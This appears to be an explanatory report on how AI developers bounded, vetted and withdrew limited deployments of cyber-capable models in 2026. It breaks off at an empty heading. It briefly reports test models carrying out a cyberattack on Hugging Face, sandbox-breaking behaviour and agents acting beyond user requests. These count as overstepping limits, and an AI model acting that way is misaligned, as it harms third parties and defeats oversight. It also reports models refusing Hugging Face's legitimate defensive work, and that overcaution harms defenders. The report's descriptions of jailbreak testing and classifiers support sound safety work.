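# How limited deployments of powerful AI systems are bounded, completed and withdrawn

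## What a limited deployment is and why developers use one

A limited deployment makes an AI system available only to chosen users, for chosen purposes or with chosen capabilities. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2026 limited deployments became a regular way to launch the models that their makers considered most useful to hackers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, a group of large technology firms and maintainers of critical software would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

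The most familiar alternative to a limited deployment is general release, in which any customer can use the model without individual vetting. A developer can also keep a model to itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed-off test environments; internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A limited deployment is a narrow form of external deployment.

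A model can affect people outside the company even before it is released. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. In a happier case, Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a new theoretical method against the mathematical problems that protect encrypted data, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, though nobody can yet use it for a practical attack.

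At the other extreme, a developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The developer no longer chooses the users, cannot see what they do, and cannot take the copies back. A developer can limit, widen or withdraw access only while the weights stay on machines that it or its cloud partners control.

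A single model can have both a general release and a limited deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the company prepared the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to offer the model broadly but reserve advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers.

### The dual-use problem

It is hard to train a model to help defenders but refuse attackers, mostly because both want the same work done. Security professionals call such a capability dual-use, and one of the flaws that Mythos Preview found illustrates the problem.

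OpenBSD is an operating system known for strong security, and many firewalls run on it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in its networking code that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) independently checked this account in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He found a fix dated 25 March in OpenBSD's public list of corrections and traced the surrounding code back about 27 years.

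An attacker would also have had the model read the code, notice the missing check and work out which network packets trigger the flaw. A defender uses those packets to prove that the flaw is real and an attacker uses them to exploit it, but this difference appears only after the model has finished its work, too late for the model to tell the two apart.

The same goes for the next step, turning a flaw (a vulnerability) into a working means of attack (an exploit). Anthropic tested this on Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed in a later version. According to figures relayed by Willison, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Security teams also want working exploits, because they help them decide which of many bugs to fix first.

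A developer therefore helps attackers if it answers everybody, but it can't refuse everybody without also turning away defenders. Forlini reported that when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack, the models refused, and the company turned to an open Chinese model instead. With a limited deployment, a developer tries to avoid both problems by considering who is asking as well as what they ask for.

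Developers also hope that a limited deployment will give defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Anthropic expected skills like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long, including to developers less committed to safety, and wanted the worst flaws repaired first. But it also expected substantial advances in AI within months, and thought that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. A head start of some months would at best be enough to secure the software on which most other systems depend, which is presumably why Anthropic began with the firms and foundations that maintain it.

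Developers' warnings about a model's danger may be justified, but they can also serve the developers' commercial interests. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it. He still thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers of widely used software had begun to describe a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports had gone from obvious junk to real findings within about a month. His account is good evidence about AI tools in general but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, whose headline figures come from Anthropic. According to Forlini, OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to offer a restricted security model as well as a safety reason to restrict it.

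### Safeguards and classifiers

Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. OpenAI uses several layers of them. It trains the model to refuse such tasks, and it runs classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. It also looks for abuse afterwards so it can act against the people responsible.

No single layer is enough. OpenAI tested Astra's trained refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one attempt in twelve for the other layers to catch.

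Classifiers also make mistakes in the opposite direction, by blocking legitimate work that resembles an attack. Developers soften this with a fallback model, a less capable or less risky model that answers when the main one is blocked or withdrawn. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.2 falls back to Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests and to Opus 5 for blocked biology requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version, Fable 5.1, and it says the protection is as robust as before. If that is right, much of what Fable 5.1 blocked was harmless.

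Safeguards can almost completely change what a customer gets. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported how three versions of OpenAI's technology handled requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as getting around a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them, the version for most approved defenders to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol for specialists, to 95%. These figures measure how often each version responded, not how well it did the work, and OpenAI also gave GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training. Still, the word "access" can mislead, because an approved defender with the 2% version could do hardly any more of this work than an ordinary customer.

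### Capability thresholds

Developers define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

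A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI restated when it assessed Astra:

- With no human help, the model can discover unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical, real-world systems and write exploits for them that work.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can invent a new plan of attack against a well-defended target and carry it out from beginning to end.

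Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, so someone has to judge whether it is met. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had been made public more recently, all in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a browser hardened with extra defences, where it escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control.

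This is strong evidence of skill, but arguably less than the wording requires, since a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading. Its assessment changed quickly. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that OpenAI had first classed a model as High in cybersecurity in February. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it applied the Critical label.

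It then released the model. A developer can still deploy a model that reaches this kind of threshold, but it must first conclude that its safeguards are good enough. The developer writes the test for this and decides whether it has passed. The test may also change. In August OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

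### Vetting, and one model as two products

If a request alone does not reveal its purpose, a developer can examine the person making it. A vetted user is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose the developer has checked before granting access. Developers usually sort vetted users into access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and permitted tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced two tiers for Daybreak, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking repairs. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for authorised research into flaws and exploits. Developers can also limit access within a tier. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rates Critical, went first to selected Red customers, with the other approved ones to follow over some weeks,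 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

A limited deployment is not always the developer's choice. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in late June OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

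Vetting customers makes it practical to sell one model as two products. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) explained that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, which has blocks on high-risk cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organisations can get Mythos, which lacks those blocks. Both start at $8 per million tokens (chunks of text) of input and $40 per million of output. Even for approved customers, Anthropic retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

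Offering a model through a product is a middle option, because the product confines the model to a purpose and so partly replaces vetting. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for flaws, can use Mythos 5.2 through it even if they are outside the company's Cyber Verification Program, Help Net Security reported.

The arrangement depends heavily on the safeguards, because anyone who defeats Fable's classifiers has in effect reached Mythos. Developers also depend on safeguards for models that don't come in pairs. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, while the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a model can more easily score well from memory on published flaws than on new ones. But if the scores are roughly right, the public was already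 using a model at least as capable at this task as one Anthropic still restricted to vetted organisations, and only safeguards kept the public from using that capability.

### The events of 2026

Most of these practices took shape, or met their first serious trouble, within eight months.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts it to Project Glasswing |
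| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic takes both offline |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores wider access after the June order |
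| 3 September | OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra, with advanced cyber capabilities reserved for a few testers |
| 6 October | Anthropic moves Glasswing's members into a standing scheme, the Cyber Verification Program |
| 5 November | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 18 November | OpenAI sets out its stage-by-stage safety reviews and confirms that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
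| 2 December | The US National Security Agency warns that discoveries by AI companies affect the security of some encryption systems |

### Three decisions to make before launch

Anyone who runs a limited deployment has to decide how to bound it, complete it and roll it back, and these decisions are easier to make before the first customer logs in.

The bounds, or scope, of a limited deployment define who may use the model, for what, with which capabilities, where, how much and until when. Narrowing the scope before launch only requires changing a plan, while narrowing it later takes away something people have built their work around. The safeguards that enforce the scope also take time to prepare. In April, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less risky Opus model before offering anything like Mythos Preview to the public.

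To complete a limited deployment, a developer needs a criterion, a condition stated in advance that ends the limited phase once it is met. The early announcements gave only vague ones. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but did not say how reliably they had to work. Forlini quoted OpenAI as saying it would widen access to Astra's cyber capabilities once it was confident of "the right calibration". Outsiders could not check either condition, and a developer that leaves its criterion vague will have to judge its own readiness while customers wait and rivals launch.

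A rollback is any reduction of access or capability after deployment, from blocking one kind of request to switching the model off. It may be a suspension, which the developer intends to reverse once stated conditions are met, or a retirement, the planned and permanent end of access. A rollback may come with very little warning. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline only days after unveiling them, O'Brien reported, and in a notice to Mythos customers it apologized and promised to restore access as soon as possible. Someone must know beforehand who can order a rollback, which customers it covers and which fallback model they will get, because some of those customers may be in the middle of fighting off an attack.

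## Setting the bounds: who, for what, where, how much and until when

To some extent, a developer can loosen one bound if it tightens another. It can offer nearly all of a model's capabilities if it admits only a few dozen firms it knows, but it will want to withhold more if it accepts applications from strangers. Project Glasswing began with few users and a very capable model, and its terms are a useful baseline for judging other programmes.

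### Glasswing's launch terms

In April Anthropic named twelve launch partners: itself; the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

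All of them received Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic expected them to search their code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure the laptops and servers on their networks, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that a system's owner has authorised. The 40 others could scan their own software and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

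Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the preview period. Afterwards, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, either through Anthropic's API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

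Partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose. It set no end date for the programme, saying only that it wanted the work to grow and continue for many months. Outsiders could therefore check whether the report was on time, but not whether the limited phase was on schedule.

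### Users

Anthropic picked Glasswing's launch partners itself. Choosing partners directly is quick, and it lets a developer start with the organisations whose repairs reach the most people. Anthropic explained this reasoning in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it added about 150 organisations in June. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many were vendors whose code lots of other organisations rely on, and the group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware much better than the first one had.

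This test measures how much harm a partner's weakness could do, but not whether the partner can keep the model away from people who would misuse it. Each new partner therefore also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The 100 million figure applied only to "most" partners, and some got in below it, so a company that wanted access could not tell from the test whether it would qualify.

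The obvious alternative is to publish entry requirements and take applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. An individual applying for the lowest tier shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one strong proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a proof can still qualify, but it must show all of the following:

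- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

None of this proves good intentions, but it makes them hard to fake, since a criminal group would need to run something close to a real testing business for a year. Stealing the login of a firm that Anthropic has approved would be easier, which is presumably why both large programmes also set rules for account security. OpenAI requires individual applicants to Daybreak to be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the right person is present. It also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives its reviewers a lot of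 discretion.

After approving an organisation, a developer must still decide who there may use the model. Anthropic allows up to 75 users under Red Team Access and 25 under Specialized Access, and in both tiers the organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application. Every administrator of the organisation's developer account counts towards the limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies again. This is harsh, but it gives administrators a reason to keep the list short. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it covers everyone in the organisation, whether or not they work in security.

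### Purposes

Developers can rarely tell a user's purpose from a request, but ownership and permission are usually documented, so they define purpose mainly by whose systems the work touches. Anthropic's standard approval covers work on a customer's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent work on bug bounties (rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws). OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. An in-house red team (employees who test their employer's systems by attacking them) must confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

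Developers also rule out some purposes for everyone. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. For example, a user with permission to test a power grid still may not turn it off.

Security firms are a harder case, because they work for clients whom the developer has never vetted. Anthropic asks them for a separate approval for each service or product, and what it allows depends on how close the client gets to the model:

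- In a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose product needs only Defense Access.
- In an unconstrained product, clients can, for example, type their own instructions to the model. Anthropic doesn't allow these yet.

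In October it had not yet begun to review constrained products either, so it has been opening the list from the safer end.

OpenAI is stricter. It bars customers from using Daybreak in anything that serves outsiders, whatever the design, and refers firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. A flat ban is easier to explain and enforce, but it disadvantages organisations, such as a small clinic or a town's water company, that have no security staff and buy their security from specialist firms. These organisations will benefit from a restricted model only if the developer lets those firms use it on their behalf.

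### Permitted capabilities

Developers most often adjust capability by removing some safeguards, but this may achieve less than customers expect. OpenAI explained in August that ordinary customers who used GPT-5.6 Sol for security work were obstructed both by guardrails outside the model that screened requests and by the model's own training to refuse. Daybreak Blue removed the screening but left the training in place, which explains why Blue customers got an answer to only 2% of advanced requests. In OpenAI's example, Sol refused, with or without the screening, to write a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less, answered the same request.

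A developer that wants to permit the most advanced work may therefore have to train a separate model, and that model is not better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on an OpenAI test of finding vulnerabilities in code and writing a good report about them. OpenAI thought this was because Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A team that mostly finds and fixes bugs may lose little by staying in the lower tier.

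Anthropic gives every tier of its Cyber Verification Program the same models and varies only the safeguards. It adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a customer with Specialized Access faces the same biology blocks as anyone else. Scoping by field makes sense because someone who tests bank networks doesn't need advanced virology for that work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a separate access programme, developed with the US government, that would give scientists the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not yet opened enrolment at the time. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of the company's services to certain institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

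A deployment can also give users the results of a capability without the capability itself. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a specific output, such as a suggested patch. Claude Security, for example, scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 but doesn't let the customer ask the model for an exploit. It returns each flaw with its type, its severity, the model's confidence and a proposed fix, which a human must approve.

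I expect this arrangement to suit most defenders, but attackers could use it too. Unless another check stopped them, they could submit a copy of a popular open-source program and receive a list of its unpatched flaws.

### Place and nationality

A developer can base a geographical bound on the country where a customer has its headquarters, the user's citizenship, or the location of the computer. These often differ, as when a Korean engineer works for an American bank on a server in Ireland.

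Glasswing's named launch partners are all headquartered in the United States. The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

Anthropic assesses later applicants case by case. According to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it considers the laws an organisation operates under and the risks that someone could divert the capabilities elsewhere or compel the organisation to give access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

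A developer that judges applicants case by case can admit a hospital network in a country where it would refuse a defence contractor. But applicants can't predict its decisions, and those it rejects may suspect political motives. A published list of eligible countries would be more predictable but much cruder, because a hostile group can register a company in a friendly country.

A developer should record users' nationality even if it doesn't plan to select them by it. If it knows only which company each user works for, it can't bar only the users covered by an order like the one of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals.

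### Volume and price

If Anthropic had divided its $100 million in credits evenly among the fifty or so initial organisations, each would have had about $2 million, enough for 16 billion tokens of output at the later price. The actual shares must have been smaller on average, because the credits also had to cover participants who joined afterwards. A good argument for this kind of subsidy is that a company that repairs widely used software protects many people who pay it nothing, so if it has to fund the scanning itself, it will probably scan less than everyone else would like.

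Price is a poor safety bound. A price of $125 per million tokens will deter a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project far more than it deters a criminal gang that expects a ransom. Mythos Preview also cost roughly three times what Anthropic now charges for Mythos 5.2, so a bound based on price may not last.

Limits on volume are more useful, because they cap what a thief can do with a stolen account before anyone notices. But Anthropic's two upper tiers limit the number of people, and one person running many automated agents can do more work than a team typing by hand. A cap on tokens would limit total use regardless of how many agents each person runs.

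The work that a model creates for other people may also need a limit, because more scanning for flaws does little good if the volunteers who receive the reports can't keep up. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

### Duration

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* described Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview" without saying when the preview would end. A developer could reasonably avoid setting a date because it can't know when its safeguards will be ready, and a deadline could push it to release the model too early or cut users off halfway through a repair.

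Both dangers come from treating the end date as a promise of general release. A developer can instead have permission expire on that date, so access stops unless a named person signs an extension. Then if the safeguards are late, someone has to decide whether to extend access and explain the decision, and if everyone forgets about the deployment, it ends by default.

Developers do set firm dates for smaller changes. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and tells customers who still have it to move to another model. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, from customers with Defense Access. Customers have time to prepare for these changes, but Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

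### The programmes compared

Google joined the two other developers on 30 September, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon and at first restricted it to chosen cyber defenders. These defenders get access through Google's Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and restricts access to approved teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* described the members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Droid Life's *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (2026) reported that Google was also working with the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models.

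The table shows Glasswing and Argon at launch, the two biology programmes as their developers first described them, and the cybersecurity tiers at around the start of December.

| Deployment | Who can get access | Permitted work | What they receive | Limits on place, volume, price or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | 12 named partners, counting Anthropic, and over 40 other organisations | Finding and fixing flaws in critical software | Claude Mythos Preview | Up to $100 million in credits, then $25/$125 per million tokens; no end date |
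| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of reported flaws | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards adjusted for defence | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The same models with safeguards adjusted for offensive testing | 75 users |
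| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authorised attacks on those systems, research into the most severe techniques | The same models with safeguards adjusted for this work | 25 users; joint review with the US government |
| Anthropic: biology programme | Scientists | Biology | Advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1 | Enrolment not yet open |
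| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking of patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Internal use only |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, vulnerability research | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including Astra | Internal use only |
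| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | As for Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber | API requests only from network addresses on an approved list |
| OpenAI: life science programme | Select institutions with service agreements | Beneficial life science research | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Review of biosafety and security controls |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | Approved teams at vetted Fairwind organisations | Cyber defence | Gemini 4 Argon | No resale or sharing; $2/$10 per million tokens, later $4/$20; no public date |

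The lowest tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI look alike but give customers different things. A professional who investigates computer break-ins can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, expect an answer in about two days and, if approved, use Mythos 5.2 with safeguards adjusted for that work. In OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same person gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards and the specialised Cyber models are unavailable.

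OpenAI has also changed the terms of its tiers. In August it described Red as open to approved individuals. By late November only organisations could apply, although some individuals might still have access as an exception. Blue users, by contrast, began to get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if they worked in an organisation approved for Red. Because terms can change within three months, an approval letter should list the models it covers as well as the name of the tier.

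GPT-6 Cyber amounts to a tier above Red, though OpenAI doesn't call it one. An organisation with Red access still needs separate approval for the model, and OpenAI must verify the organisation's security setup before anyone there can use it.

Google's restriction was the least targeted of the group. Google had built Argon for long tasks in software, law and finance as well as security, but lawyers and accountants had to wait along with everyone else. It planned to admit paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan next. OpenAI's split release of Astra meant its ordinary customers didn't have to wait, but that approach depends much more on the safeguards.

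### The dispute over who gets in

The choice of users has caused more argument than any other bound. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had privately lobbied Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was working on a formal programme to decide who would get Mythos 5 but had given no timeline.

"Kingmakers" is a fair word for part of the problem, because Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and as launch partners they could work with Mythos Preview while most of their competitors could not. The lobbying shows that outsiders thought access was valuable, but it is weaker evidence that lacking access harmed anyone. For a full account, we would need to compare break-ins or lost contracts at firms inside and outside the programme.

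OpenAI has presented its approach as more open than Anthropic's, though the contrast was never that sharp. OpenAI wrote in August that "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders is crucial", and individuals can apply to Daybreak Blue. But according to AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders at the end of April, after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Anthropic had opened an early version of its verification programme to independent researchers and small firms that month. The newsletter's author, who had applied, could name only three companies in the first group, but may well have missed some.

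Whether a developer should choose a few large organisations or many small ones depends mostly on whether the benefit reaches people who don't have access to the model. When a company repairs a flaw in an operating system, for example, everyone who installs the update is safer. The 100 million test fits this kind of work well, since a few well-placed organisations can do a great deal and each additional user adds a chance of theft or misuse.

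The benefits of other defensive work don't spread in this way. A repair to Windows doesn't help a hospital find a forgotten server or respond to a break-in. The hospital's staff need a capable model themselves for that. Hugging Face learned this in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it during an attack. The case for admitting many small organisations is therefore much stronger for incident response, and admitting them for this work is less risky because it rarely requires a new exploit.

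Maintainers of small open-source projects fall between these two cases. Their code may be used in thousands of products, but they often work unpaid and have no company to apply through. Anthropic let them request access from the start through a separate scheme for open-source developers, and they can now apply for Defense Access as individuals. In August it added a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help maintainers find and patch flaws. The fund began with a small number of larger grants, so most maintainers will benefit, if at all, through somebody else's project.

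Foreign organisations complain instead that the US government takes part in reviewing their applications for Specialized Access. An electricity company in an allied country can apply for Defense Access like anyone else, but it needs Specialized Access to simulate a serious attack on its own grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad, and so acknowledges that the decision isn't its alone.

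Anthropic's broader reply is that it never wanted the group to stay small. In June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. It limited access because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* defends early access for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies by arguing that protecting them also protects the people who rely on them.

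These replies justify starting with a small group, but not leaving applicants to guess at the rules. Anthropic has made the rules clearer since the spring. It now publishes what evidence each tier requires, lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and gives people who qualify for a lower tier that access while it considers the rest of their application.

### A model scope statement

A developer can and should state the bounds of a limited deployment on one page, because the people who enforce them will not look through a long contract when something goes wrong. The statement below is for an invented company, Northmoor, which wants to offer an invented model, Tern 4, to makers of hospital software. Every number in it is a placeholder that a developer would replace using its own judgement. Northmoor would attach its rules on monitoring, completion and rollback as separate documents.

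| Term | Northmoor's statement for Tern 4 |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Priya Raman, director of deployment, owns this statement. Jonas Lindqvist acts when she is away. Only they may widen the scope; any duty officer may narrow it. |
| Users | Twelve makers of hospital software and three open-source teams, listed in Annex A. Each may name up to 20 users. Northmoor verifies the identity of every user and records their employer, country of work and, where the law permits, nationality. |
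| Selection | We chose organisations whose software runs in at least 200 hospitals, or whose code such software depends on. We answer other applicants within ten working days and give a reason for each refusal. Helen Osei, who took no part in the selection, hears appeals. |
| Purposes | Finding, confirming and repairing flaws in software that the user's organisation makes or maintains. |
| Outside the scope | Tests on a working hospital's systems, work for clients, resale, and any sharing of access. |
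| Capabilities | Tern 4 may read code, write patches and build an exploit to confirm a flaw on an isolated test machine. Blocks on malware that spreads by itself, and all biology safeguards, stay on. |
| Place | Users may work from the 14 countries in Annex B, on their employer's devices and network. |
| Volume | Two billion tokens per organisation per month. No organisation sends a volunteer project more than ten reports a week, and a person reproduces each flaw before reporting it. |
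| Price | Free up to the monthly limit for open-source teams. Other organisations pay the standard rate for Tern 3. |
| Start and end | Access starts on 1 February 2027 and stops at 18:00 UTC on 30 July 2027. |
| Extension | Priya Raman may extend access once, by up to 60 days. She must sign the extension by 16 July and publish her reasons. If she does nothing, access stops. |

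## Making the bounds hold

Enforcing a bound requires a way to check whether users keep to it. Northmoor can write that hospital software makers may use Tern 4 only on their own code, but unless it can detect when someone uses the model on a competitor's product, it is relying on users to comply voluntarily.

Northmoor can automatically enforce limits on tokens and accounts because its servers count both. Purpose and nationality are much harder to check, because a developer has to rely on documents and on what users tell it. A bound can fail even when everyone involved is honest, because an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself over many steps) may do something its user never asked for.

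### Vetting and contracts

OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, according to Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. It may also ask applicants what security work they want to do and in which workspace (a separate area of their account). Only if these answers are kept after approval can a reviewer compare them with later activity and notice, for example, that an organisation that applied to review its own code has started probing strangers' login pages.

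Vetting checks an applicant only at one point in time. Afterwards, employees leave, companies change owners, and thieves steal logins. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the recent misuse the company had seen involved stolen credentials of business customers. A thief who logs in as an approved hospital supplier is trusted as that supplier, at least until the thief's behaviour raises suspicion.

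Contracts have a different weakness, because a customer who breaks one is unlikely to report it. OpenAI bans customers from using Daybreak to serve outsiders, and makes the ban easier to check by telling them to reserve a workspace for internal security work. A reseller's traffic could be hard to spot in a workspace that also handles thousands of ordinary requests from the company's app, but any traffic from the app in a reserved workspace is a violation. Where they can, developers should write other bounds so that a breach looks different from normal use.

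A signed promise also gives the developer clear grounds for ending access or suing. The threat of either will deter a security firm, which has a reputation to protect, much more than it will deter a criminal using a false name.

### Approved networks

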